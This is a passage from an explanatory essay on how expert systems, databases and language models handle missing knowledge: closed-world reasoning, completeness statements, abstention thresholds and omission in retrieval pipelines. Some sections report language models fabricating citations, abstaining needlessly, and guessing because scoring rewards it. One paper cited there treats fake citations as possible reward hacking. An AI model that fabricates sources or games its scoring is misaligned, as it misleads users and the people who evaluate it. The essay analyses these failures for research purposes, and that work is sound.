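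The journalists also found that assistants sometimes denied that material existed when they had failed to find it. Perplexity claimed that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, when RTP had published relevant articles. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it found nothing about this on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The evaluator called this a logical error. Perplexity had applied the closed-world rule to a news site, which is not a complete record of what Musk has done.

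Heise online reports that 20% of answers in this test had significant deficiencies in accuracy and 14% had significant deficiencies in context, a category that includes leaving out important details. Looking things up therefore did not simply replace false statements with omissions. False statements were more common, although evaluators can also spot them more easily than omissions.

The figures describe assistants from mid-2025, several generations of models ago, and were already changing then. ASIS, an association for security professionals, reports that 51% of answers in a BBC study from February 2025 had significant issues, compared with 37% in the later study. The 37% is presumably for the BBC's part of the later study, since the overall figure was 45%.

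### Agents that remember

AI agents increasingly store notes about their users and tasks from one session to the next. These notes are a knowledge base that the model maintains, so they can go out of date like any other. If a user moves from Paris to Lyon and the agent doesn't update its notes, it will keep recommending restaurants in Paris.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, studied how errors enter these memories and where they appear. They ran four systems, including ordinary retrieval and two dedicated memory programs (Mem0 and EverMemOS), on long conversations. They recorded every operation that wrote, changed or read a memory, and collected 1,514 errors. For 160 failures, they then identified the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer. They found that the failures came from recurring problems in these operations, such as losing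 information and retrieving the wrong material.

A bad update can do as much harm as a missed one. In an example from the paper, a system stores a user's preference correctly, then overwrites it with something false, and gives a wrong answer much later. Telling an agent to update its memory more often could therefore reduce errors from missed updates but increase errors from bad ones. The paper does not show which kind of error is more common.

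As with the hospital's lead alert, the answer alone does not show when the fault began or what caused it. Deng and colleagues therefore stored which operations had produced each memory and which later operations had used it. This resembles Doyle's record of reasons, but it is used to diagnose failures afterwards and does not withdraw conclusions automatically. Even with this record, and using the better of two search methods, GPT-5.4 identified the faulty operation in only 46% of failures overall. The rate was 88% for failures from ordinary retrieval and 35% for those from EverMemOS. Prompts revised using the diagnoses still improved performance by up to 7.6 percentage points.

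### What dates and live search can repair

A system that knows the date of each source can choose the newer of two versions and phrase old information correctly. "A vaccine trial is under way in Oxford" was false in 2025, but "a BBC page from 2006 described a vaccine trial in Oxford" would have been true. Sometimes a system can detect an outdated statement without a newer source, by comparing the dates in it with the current date. In June 2025, Copilot wrote that two NASA astronauts were expected to return to Earth in February, although February had already passed.

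A page's date does not show whether its facts have changed since. It gives t in the staleness formula, but c depends on the subject. A page from 2006 is a good source for the length of the Nile but a poor one for the state of vaccine research. A developer who excludes every page older than a year will remove many outdated claims, but also true facts that nobody has had reason to republish, so the system's coverage will fall. The newest page can also be wrong if its author copied an old figure.

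Live search makes t smaller by looking for current pages when the question is asked. It can find the new fact, which a date on an old page cannot supply. But old pages stay on the web, and the assistants in the broadcasters' test, which cited web pages, still relied on some that were years out of date. Search also cannot find unpublished changes, such as the new amiodarone code, which existed only inside the hospital's own systems. In the case of the Pope, the system had already retrieved the right page, so another search would not have helped unless the model gave the page more weight than what it had learned in training.

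## Recording where knowledge is complete

An up-to-date timetable can still lack a flight, and its entries don't show whether one is missing. The main remedy from database research is to store a record of where the facts are complete alongside the facts themselves. When a fact is missing, a system can then answer "no" in the complete parts and "unknown" elsewhere. This approach is called the local closed-world assumption.

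In 1989, Amihai Motro, a database researcher, divided database integrity into validity and completeness. A database is valid if it contains no false information, and complete if it contains all the true information in its field. A timetable that lists only the 8:00 flight from Vancouver to Chicago, when another leaves at 18:00, is valid but incomplete. Adding a nonexistent noon flight would make it invalid as well. Ordinary database checks mostly protect validity. They can reject a flight that lands before it takes off, but they cannot detect a missing one.

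Motro wanted each database answer to come with a statement of how far it was valid and complete. *Identifying the Extent of Completeness of Query Answers over Partially Complete Databases* (Razniewski, Korn and colleagues) credits him with the first formal treatment of partially complete databases. He showed how to work out whether the answer to one query is complete from statements about the completeness of answers to other queries.

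### Gaps that a null can mark

Databases already marked some gaps with a null, a special entry that fills a field with no value. *Completeness of Queries over SQL Databases* (Nutt and Razniewski, 2012) explains the problems with nulls using the example of a school database that stores each student's name, class and home town. A null under "home town" may mean that the secretary has not entered the town yet. A null under "class" may mean that the student is taught at home and has no class.

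SQL, the standard database language, handles nulls with three truth values: true, false and unknown. Comparing a null with anything gives "unknown", and a query returns only the rows for which its condition is true. Suppose John comes from Chester but his home town is null. A query for students from Chester leaves him out, and so does a query for students from anywhere else. Anyone who adds the two lists together will be one student short, with no warning. The logic distinguishes "unknown" from "false", but the result treats them alike. (OPS5 had the opposite problem, since its test for "not red" accepted a block of unrecorded colour.)

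The two meanings of null can also require different answers. Suppose class 1a specialises in arts and has a null for its form teacher, and someone asks which classes have a form teacher who is also the form teacher of an arts class. Class 1a belongs in the answer if it has a form teacher whose name is missing, because 1a is itself an arts class, but not if it has no form teacher. SQL leaves it out in both cases. Nutt and Razniewski show that a database containing both kinds of null needs a way to tell them apart, and give an encoding that works in standard SQL systems.

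No encoding of nulls can show that a student is missing from a database, because a student whom nobody entered has no row to put a null in. The school district that prompted this research had a central database, but its schools could choose how much to enter. Officials who needed statistics could not tell whether an item missing from a result did not exist or had not been entered.

### The open world of OWL

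OWL, a standard language for describing concepts and their relations on the web, uses the open-world assumption. This suits the web, where many people publish overlapping facts and no single source has them all.

In OWL, a "no" can still follow from what an author has written. If the author states that nobody is both a student and a teacher, and that Ann is a teacher, it follows that Ann is not a student. An author can also close a list by stating that Monday's flights are exactly the two listed. Stating only that there are at most two is not enough, because in OWL, unlike in Clark's completion, different names can stand for the same thing. A third flight number might be another name for one of the two flights. Without such statements, OWL avoids false negatives but results in under-closure.

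The open-world reading also gives no protection if the query software ignores it. OWL is commonly used with RDF, a format that stores facts as triples such as "Tarantino, directed, *Pulp Fiction*". Darari, Razniewski and Nutt (2014), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements*, point out that people often treat RDF data as incomplete, while SPARQL, its standard query language, usually treats it as complete. A SPARQL query for people with no recorded spouse will include married people whose spouse nobody entered, and a user could easily take them to be single.

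### An agent that lists a directory

A software agent can sometimes find out for itself where its information is complete. In the early 1990s, Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld at the University of Washington worked on a "softbot", an agent that carried out tasks by issuing commands to a UNIX computer. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes how the softbot used local closed-world information.

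The agent began with little information about the computer's files, so it could not assume that a file didn't exist just because it had no record of it. But a purely open-world agent could not finish a task such as "write-protect every file in the directory /tex", because it could never establish that it had found them all. The command `ls -a` solves this by listing every file in a directory. Suppose the agent runs it on /tex and finds `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex`. It stores these two facts in one database, and in a second database it stores the statement that the first contains every file in /tex. With that statement, the agent doesn't have to record separately that each of an unlimited number of other possible files is not in /tex.

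To decide whether a fact is true, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. It looks for the fact in the first database. If the fact is there, the agent returns the stored value, true or false.
2. If the fact is not there, the agent checks whether the second database implies that its information on this matter is complete.
3. If so, the fact is false. Otherwise it is unknown.

The agent can therefore answer that `notes.txt` is not in /tex. If it has never listed /papers, it must answer that it does not know whether `notes.txt` is there. Golden and colleagues stress that the first answer is based on an action that returned complete information, whereas Reiter's rule assumes completeness.

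The agent's own later actions can destroy completeness. Suppose it has also recorded the length of every file in /tex.

| Action | Still has every file in /tex? | Still has every length? |
|---|---|---|
| Move a file out | Yes | Yes, for the files that remain |
| Compress a file | Yes | No, the new length is unknown |
| Move in a file of unknown length | Yes, because it records the move | No |
| Delete all the files | Yes, there are none | Yes, there are none |

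After compressing a file, the agent no longer knows that file's length, so it has to withdraw the statement that it knows every length, even though only one is missing. If a later step in its plan needs all the lengths, it can postpone the compression until after that step. If it moves in a new file, it can restore completeness by measuring the file.

Like truth maintenance, this bookkeeping works only for changes the program has information about, and the method assumes there are no others. In practice, the softbot relaxed this assumption by giving its entries expiry times, including those about completeness.

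Golden and colleagues tested the softbot with and without the record of completeness on two sets of problems, which mostly involved searching for files and moving them.

| Problems | Record of completeness | Plans examined | Steps executed | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | With | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22, of which 13 solvable | Without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
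| 14, all solvable | With | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14, all solvable | Without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Without the record, the agent failed to finish nine problems within the limit of 100 seconds each. Those nine account for about 900 of its total of 1,126 seconds, so most of the benefit came from avoiding a few long searches. With the record, it finished every problem and could give up quickly when a goal was impossible.

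The tests measured speed rather than the accuracy of negative answers, but they show why a justified "no" is useful. Golden and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. If the airline has no such fare and the agent has recorded that the airline's list is complete, the agent can stop searching. Without that record, it has to try every travel agent in the telephone directory and may call some of them twice.

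### When a record justifies a "no"

As in the directory example, a missing entry in any source justifies a "no" only if someone has established that the source is complete for some scope, and if the question's scope lies inside it. *When Absence Is Evidence*, which tests language models on this rule, writes the second condition as S(q) ⊆ S(E), where S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope the evidence covers.

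In *Completeness Statements about RDF Data Sources and Their Use for Query Answering* (2013), Darari, Nutt and colleagues proposed a way to write such scopes so that programs could use them. A completeness statement declares that a source contains every true fact of a given kind. Their example uses a simplified version of DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. It lists Quentin Tarantino as the director of *Reservoir Dogs*, *Pulp Fiction* and *Kill Bill*, and as an actor in *Desperado* and *Pulp Fiction*. One statement declares this version complete for films that Tarantino directed.

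The database has no entry saying that Tarantino directed *Desperado*. Its list of films he directed is declared complete, so the missing entry means that he did not direct it, which is correct.

If a user asks whether Tarantino acted in *Reservoir Dogs*, the database again has no entry, but the completeness statement covers only directing, so the answer is "unknown". He played Mr Brown, so a closed-world system would have wrongly returned "no".

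Questions that combine several kinds of fact need a longer check. Suppose a user asks for all films Tarantino both directed and acted in. To find out whether DBpedia's answer is complete, we take an arbitrary film X that belongs in the true answer and check whether the database must contain every fact needed to find it.

1. X is a film directed by Tarantino, so the statement guarantees that the database lists it as a film and lists him as its director.
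2. Tarantino also acted in X, but no statement guarantees that the database contains this fact.
3. X could therefore be missing from the answer, as *Reservoir Dogs* is.

A second database, LinkedMDB, has an additional statement that it is complete for the actors in every film Tarantino directed. This guarantees the fact in step 2, so LinkedMDB's answer is complete. Darari and colleagues proved that, for queries of this basic kind, the check succeeds exactly when the statements guarantee a complete answer. The check uses only the query and the statements, not the stored films. A failed check does not prove that something is missing, since DBpedia might still contain every relevant fact.

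The check is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. Darari and colleagues expected it to be fast in practice, since queries and statements are usually short.

### Answers that are complete in part

A pass-or-fail check is of little use when most of an answer is complete. In their 2015 paper, Razniewski and colleagues extended the method to show which parts of an answer are complete. Their example is a network company's database of equipment warnings. On Thursday, the database has all of this week's reports for Monday and Wednesday but is missing some of Tuesday's. A user asks for this week's warnings about devices that a hardware team is repairing. The database returns three warnings, one for each day from Monday to Wednesday.

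The database also has gaps in its repair records, because teams A, B and C send theirs automatically but team D does not. But the list of teams is complete and shows that only A and B are hardware teams, so the missing records from D cannot affect the answer. The system can mark the answer as complete for Monday and Wednesday. For Tuesday, it shows the user one warning but does not guarantee that there were no others.

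Without those marks, a missing Tuesday warning would have been a silent omission. The user can see from them that Tuesday needs checking and that Monday and Wednesday do not, although the marks do not supply the warning itself.

When a database can't answer a query completely, a system can also replace it with the closest query that the database can answer completely. In *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries*, Corman, Nutt and Savković (2024) study how to find such a query. It may be narrower than the original, such as a request for Monday's warnings instead of the whole week's, or it may be broader. For example, DBpedia cannot guarantee a complete list of the films that Tarantino both directed and acted in, but it can give a complete list of those he directed. That list includes every film the user wants along with some others, and the user can check the casts elsewhere.

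### Mixing open and closed data

Many organisations need both readings of the same data. Suppose a company's OWL description states that every employee has a manager, but Ben's entry does not name one. A program that reasons in OWL infers that Ben has a manager whose name is unknown. A program that checks data quality should report that the entry is incomplete. SHACL, a 2017 web standard designed for such checks, treats a missing required value as an error.

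Running the two programs separately can produce false alarms. If another rule states that the head of a department manages everyone in it, Ben's manager can be inferred from his department, but a checker that reads only the stored entries will still report an error. Similarly, in Reiter's example of the supplier Acme, a table lookup missed a part that a rule implied.

Researchers now study databases in which some relations are closed and others are open. Belardinelli and colleagues cite work from 2024 to 2026 on how this mixture affects validation and query answering, and report that the gap between open-world reasoning and closed-world validation still matters in data systems. Closing a whole relation is simpler than writing completeness statements but less precise. For example, the relation "directed" would be either closed or open for all directors, so nobody could declare it complete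 for Tarantino alone.

### Who makes the declarations

Completeness statements have to come from someone who knows the subject well enough to make them. Darari and colleagues expected publishers to provide them because they would make the publishers' data more valuable. The film database IMDb already labels some cast lists "verified as complete", and Wikipedia has a template for marking complete lists. But in 2015 Razniewski and colleagues found the template on only about 500 Wikipedia pages. About 5,000 more stated completeness in ordinary sentences, which a database program cannot use directly. They found a completeness statement for the list of cities in Bulgaria but none for the list for France, which left out small places.

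For some subjects, nobody can declare a record complete, because there is no definite list to compare it with. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. Playing the violin was one, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count.

Their survey also describes ways to obtain declarations without asking an expert, such as looking for published totals. If a biography states that Marie Curie supervised eight students and the database lists eight, the list is complete, and the system can infer that she did not supervise Louis de Broglie. This inference requires all eight names to be correct, because a wrong name would mean that a real student is missing. If she won 37 awards and the database lists two, its coverage is about 5%, and the absence of an award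 is very weak evidence that she didn't win it.

When no total is available, a program can estimate one from the pattern of people's edits. Let D be the number of items of some kind in the database, n the number that people edited in a recent period, and f the number of those that only one edit touched. The estimated true total is

D / (1 − f/n).

If the database has 200 items, and 10 of the 50 recently edited ones were touched only once, the estimated coverage is 80% and the estimated total is 200/0.8, or 250. The reasoning is that if people keep adding or editing items that no other edit has touched, many items are probably still missing. On Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, estimators of this kind converged on the true total for five of the eight classes tested. An estimated coverage of 80% does not justify a flat "no", but it can be used as r in the earlier formula. With r = 0.8,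 if half the candidate facts are true, about 17% of "no" answers will be wrong.

Other programs predict completeness from signs such as how well known a person is or whether the entry has stopped changing. In tests, a combination of such signs scored at least 90% for nine of the ten relations, on a measure that balances false and missed predictions. The exception was the spouse relation, where it was hard to predict whether a person had more spouses than the database listed.

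Declarations of completeness also go out of date. If an airline adds a flight, a declaration that its timetable is complete becomes false, even though nobody has edited the timetable or the declaration. Darari and colleagues suggest limiting declarations in time, for example to Tarantino's films of 2010 instead of all his films. A declaration about a past year is much less likely to become false, but it cannot justify answering "no" about a later film. They also suggest updating declarations automatically from a log of edits, which works only if the data is edited soon after the facts change.

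If a source is falsely declared complete, a system can wrongly answer "no" where it would otherwise have answered "unknown". Suppose ten sources are declared complete. Nine are, but the tenth is the earlier source with 60% coverage, which gave 200 wrong answers among 700 "no" answers. If the other nine are the same size, they add 4,500 "no" answers, all correct. Across all ten sources, 200 of the 5,200 "no" answers are wrong, or about 4%, compared with 29% for the tenth source alone. Imperfect declarations can therefore still be useful, but for anyone who consults the tenth source, 29% of "no" answers are wrong, and the declaration gives them a reason not to check.

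A declaration of completeness can also become outdated when the data change. If someone had declared the drug lists behind the Boston hospital's antiplatelet alert complete a month before the outside service lost them, the declaration would have remained in place, and even a program that followed the scope rule would have raised the same false alarms.

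## What this history predicts for language models, and whether the trade is unavoidable

The failures of expert systems and databases suggest five predictions about language models that answer from documents or tools. For each prediction, the table gives a result that would count against it.

| Prediction | Basis in older systems | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication falls. | PUFF could conclude only what followed from its rules and the patient's data. | Answers contain as many unsupported claims with sources as without. |
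| Omission rises or becomes the main error. | MYCIN skipped rules with an unknown condition, and its conclusions did not show this. | Answers include as many relevant facts with sources as without, and false statements still outnumber omissions. |
| Empty results become false negatives. | Prolog concludes "not P" when it fails to prove P. | Models report that they found nothing, and answer "no" only when the source is complete. |
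| Models repeat outdated sources confidently. | A closed-world system with an old timetable lists flights that no longer exist. | Models usually date old information or check it against a newer source. |
| Failures cluster at the edge of coverage. | INTERNIST-1 could not name a disease missing from its knowledge base. | Error rates are similar whether the source covers a question fully, partly or not at all. |

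The prediction about omission contains two claims, that sources make omission a model's main error and that they make it more frequent. The first can be true without the second. Suppose that without sources, 20% of a model's answers contain a fabrication and 10% leave out something important. With sources, fabrication falls to 5% and omission stays at 10%. Omission is now the main error, but the model has not traded fabrication for omission, because omission did not increase. If omission had risen to 15%, there would have been a trade. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to test the same model on the same questions with and without sources, and they need a list of what a full answer to each question would contain.

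### How a language model differs from an expert system

A language model can fill gaps in its documents, rightly or wrongly, with what it learned in training. Training also gives it a rough estimate of how likely a fact is before it searches, which is enough to justify answering "almost certainly not" to a question about Bob Dylan and the anthem of Vanuatu.

A language model can also search again. If a Prolog program fails to prove something, running it again on the same facts changes nothing, but a model can rephrase its query or try another source. Suppose that 80% of the relevant facts are somewhere in the documents it can reach, and that each search has a 75% chance of finding any given one of them, independently of earlier searches. One search covers 60% of the relevant facts, and three cover about 79%. If half the candidate facts are true, the share of "no" answers that are wrong falls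 from 29% to 18%. More searches can't raise coverage above 80%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a second query may miss a document for the same reason as the first.

The third difference is that a language model can put its doubts into words. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. But confidence in a claim is different from confidence that nothing is missing. A model can be rightly certain of the 8:00 flight to Chicago without suspecting there is another at 18:00. To express doubt that its answer is complete, it has to judge whether the timetable lists every flight, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.

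### What language models might learn from Cyc

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI system should have and argues that the language models of the time struggled with most of them. Several of the 16 concern missing knowledge. A system should have an accurate picture of what it does and doesn't know. It should distinguish failing to conclude P from concluding that P is false. It should also revise earlier answers when new information arrives and, in some critical applications, tell people that it has done so.

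In one of their examples, a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of a claim, and it cited a convincing but fabricated article, which it attributed to a real medical journal. In another, ChatGPT abstained needlessly. It stated that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when asked whether he dies during the play, it replied that there was no way to know.

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining language models with Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of everyday knowledge. Cyc could reject a model's false claims, derive further consequences from what the model had written, explain answers step by step, and provide training text about things people rarely write down. The model could draft new entries for Cyc. Rejecting false claims would not reduce omissions, but deriving consequences might. For example, a rule linking cholera to dangerous fluid loss could have added the missing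 treatment to MYCIN's advice.

Cyc would also bring its own gaps, since Lenat and Marcus concede that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough. Cyc's failure to derive a statement is not good evidence that the statement is false, because the knowledge base may lack a fact or the derivation may take too long. Cyc has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, which work within time limits. It once had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but its developers switched it off after noticing that over a million queries in a row had timed out.

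The paper does not test a combined system. In its one trial, GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's logical language, and the translation had the date touching the object. GPT-3 was an early model, so this failure is weak evidence about current ones. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) points out that Cyc is proprietary and complex, so access may be a more lasting obstacle.

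### Answering only above a threshold

A simpler way to reduce false answers is to have a system answer only when it is confident enough. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Its developer then has it estimate the probability that each answer is right, and reply "I don't know" if the estimate is below a threshold. It now gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and leaves 40 unanswered. The threshold has removed 25 wrong answers, but also 15 right ones.

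The threshold removed 25 errors and 15 right answers without adding to the system's knowledge. A higher threshold would remove more of both. Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing a point on a trade-off curve between avoiding errors and keeping right answers.

The developer now adds a good source, and the system gets 80 questions right and 5 wrong, with 15 unanswered. The source has shifted the whole curve, because the original system could answer at most 70 questions correctly at any threshold.

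| System | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Share of given answers that are right | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70 | −20 |
| Uses a threshold | 55 | 5 | 40 | 92% | 55 | 40 |
| Uses a threshold and a good source | 80 | 5 | 15 | 94% | 80 | 65 |

Developers of retrieval systems often make both changes at once, by giving a model documents and telling it to answer only from them. If fabrication then falls, the documents may have helped the model find right answers, or the instruction may only have made it answer less often. Counting the right answers helps show which happened. If there are more of them, the curve has shifted. If their number falls too, the system may only have moved along the old curve.

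The 40 unanswered questions are open abstentions, so the user can look for the answers elsewhere. If the 100 items are instead candidate facts for a single report, and the model leaves out every candidate below the threshold without saying so, the report contains 55 true facts and 5 false ones, and the threshold has caused 15 silent omissions.

Real models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The newer model made far fewer errors and gave almost as many right answers, though more than half of its answers were wrong. Because these are different models, the newer one may have both a higher threshold for answering and a better curve.

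In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran a cleaner test that changed the procedure but not the model. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers can also set the balance between answering and abstaining during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

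### Why models guess

Even if models can abstain, they still often guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both training and scoring encourage guessing. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, whether or not a source supports it.

The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Such a model gives every text a probability, so we can also use it to sort valid texts from errors, by calling a text valid if its probability is above a certain cutoff. Suppose we test this sorting on a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

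error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ.

Here V/E is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model is calibrated at the cutoff. Both are small in the cases that matter. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to make δ small. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model that hasn't learned a particular person's birthday can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, and it will generate wrong ones too. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if every birthday in the data is correct.

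Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. In the example with 100 questions, this scoring ranks the system with a threshold last, although that system makes 25 fewer errors than the one that always answers.

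Their remedy is to put the penalty in the question's instructions. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) and abstaining earns 0, then a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, as in the last column of the table above, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. A model that knows the penalty can guess freely in a quiz and be careful about an elevator's capacity.

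The argument also applies to models that can search because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. This supports the prediction that search will reduce fabrication, but it also gives a reason to expect some to remain, mostly on questions the sources don't answer.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that better scoring would not be enough, because the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so models learn to sound sure even if the benchmarks change. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two possible causes of fabrication, that models can't recall a fact and that training has rewarded them for not abstaining, but don't separate the two experimentally. Its own experiment compares questions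 about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system could avoid hallucinating entirely if it looked up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a system would resemble a small expert system, except that it would treat a missing entry as unknown instead of false.

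Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that nobody wants an intelligent machine to give only the answers it has stored. If we tell it that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, it should work out twice 1. He thinks drawing conclusions beyond the stored cases always carries some risk of error, because the future may not resemble the past. This is a good objection to the database as a model of intelligence, but it does not show that a system must state its riskier conclusions without a warning.

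Scoring can also encourage omission. If a grader only subtracts points for false claims in a long answer, an empty answer is the safest. Kalai and colleagues list omitting details, hedging and asking questions as ways to signal uncertainty. Readers can see a hedge or a question, but they will not notice a missing detail unless they already expected it.

### Validity and breadth

Several theorems address whether a system can avoid false statements without leaving out true ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an algorithm and an opponent. Both know a list of possible languages, each an infinite set of strings. We can think of the strings as statements and a language as the set of all true statements.

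The opponent secretly chooses a language, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that each eventually appears. After each turn, the algorithm must produce a string the opponent has not yet shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings belong to K, a requirement called validity. Breadth means being able to produce the full range of K, not just a narrow part.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm can achieve validity for every countable list of languages, meaning any list that we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that, even for some simple lists, no algorithm can always identify the opponent's language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves validity by moving to ever narrower languages that fit the examples, so it may eventually produce only a tiny part of K.

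A small example shows how validity and breadth can conflict. Suppose the possible languages are the set of all integers, the set of integers from −1 up, the set from −2 up, and so on. The opponent has shown 3, −5, 0 and 7. The algorithm can safely produce 8, 9 and 10, which belong to every language on the list. It can't safely produce −6, which is valid if K contains all integers but an error if K starts at −5.

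The opponent can defeat any algorithm meant to achieve both full validity and full breadth, using a strategy adapted from the proof of Gold's result.

1. The opponent shows numbers from −5 up until the algorithm is ready to produce exactly the remaining numbers in that set. This must happen eventually, because K might be that set.
2. It then shows −6, and continues with numbers from −6 up until the algorithm's range matches the larger set.
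3. It does the same with −7, −8 and so on, forever.

The opponent eventually shows every whole number, so K is the set of all whole numbers. But the algorithm's range keeps returning to sets that lack infinitely many negative numbers, so the algorithm never settles on full breadth.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved a general version in which the examples are drawn at random. If Gold's problem has no solution for a list of languages, as is the case for most interesting lists, then no system that generates text piece by piece, including today's language models, can reach both validity and full breadth. Allowing a system to miss a finite number of strings does not help if its range must eventually stop changing.

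Full breadth is a strict requirement, though, and a weaker one changes the result. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the strings of K in a fixed order and calculate what share of the first N the algorithm produces over the whole game. The lower density is the limit inferior of this share as N grows, roughly the lowest level to which it keeps returning. They found an algorithm that reaches validity with a lower density of at least 1/8 for every countable list.

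Their later paper, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), raises the guarantee to 1/2 and shows that no algorithm can do better. Even an algorithm that knew K from the start could guarantee only half, because it gets no credit for strings that the opponent has already shown, and the opponent can always take the first string that neither side has used.

These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem, because an algorithm whose range is too narrow at every moment can still cover a lot over time. In the number example, the algorithm can wait until the opponent has shown −100 and then safely produce −6, if −6 is still unused.

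The later paper also considers an opponent who reveals only part of K. If that part has lower density α in K, the best possible guarantee is α/2, so when the examples cover 60% of K, the output is guaranteed to cover only 30%. As with a database, coverage depends on what the source contains. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that may keep making errors at a fixed rate, and leaves open when a higher error rate allows more breadth.

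### What a search tool changes

None of these theorems settles whether a language model with a search tool must trade fabrication for omission. In the game, the algorithm sees only true examples, gets no feedback, and can't ask whether a particular string belongs to K. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if it also sees examples labelled as outside K, it can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list. For instance, if K starts at −5, labelling −6 as outside K is enough to reveal the starting point.

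Their impossibility theorem covers some tools. A system can simulate a code interpreter, so adding one does not avoid the conflict. But a search engine can return facts that no computation on the training data would produce, such as today's flight schedule. A model can therefore use it to check a claim before making it, which is close to testing whether the claim belongs to K.

If the tool searches an accurate, current timetable and finds the 18:00 flight, the flight belongs in the answer. If it finds nothing, that result works as a "not in K" label only if the timetable is complete for that route and day.

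A model in ordinary use can also abstain, which the game does not allow, and most questions people ask have short, finite answers. The theorems concern infinite languages and what happens after some unknown number of examples, so they do not limit how well a model can list two Monday flights. A model given a complete timetable can report both flights without inventing any. If the timetable lists only the morning flight, the model needs another source, or something it learned in training, to report the evening flight without guessing.

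## Errors and omissions in answers drawn from retrieved documents

A language model can leave out a fact even if its sources contain it. In a system that answers from retrieved documents, a fact reaches the reader only if it survives four steps:

1. Somebody puts a document containing the fact into the collection that the system searches.
2. The retriever finds the right passage and hands it to the model.
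3. The model picks that passage out from the others it has received.
4. The model includes the fact in its answer.

Suppose a document collection contains 90% of the facts relevant to a set of questions, the retriever fetches 80% of those, and the model reports 90% of the ones it receives. If the model adds no facts of its own, its answers contain about 65% of the relevant facts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9).

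| Step | Facts lost | Facts left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 100 | 900 |
| Search | 180 | 720 |
| Selection and writing | 72 | 648 |

Together, the three stages lose more than a third of the facts, though none of their percentages looks bad alone. For the answers to contain 95% of the facts, each stage would have to keep just over 98% of what it received.

The usual test, faithfulness, checks an answer's claims against the retrieved text. All 648 reported facts pass, so the answers get a perfect score even though 352 facts are missing. Checking the retrieved text against the answers would reveal only 72 of the missing facts. Finding the 180 that the retriever missed requires another search of the collection, and finding the 100 that the collection lacks requires a list from another source.

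A faithfulness test can penalize a more complete answer. If the model supplies half of the 352 missing facts from its training, its coverage rises to 82%. But the retrieved text does not support those 176 true additions, so the test counts them as errors.

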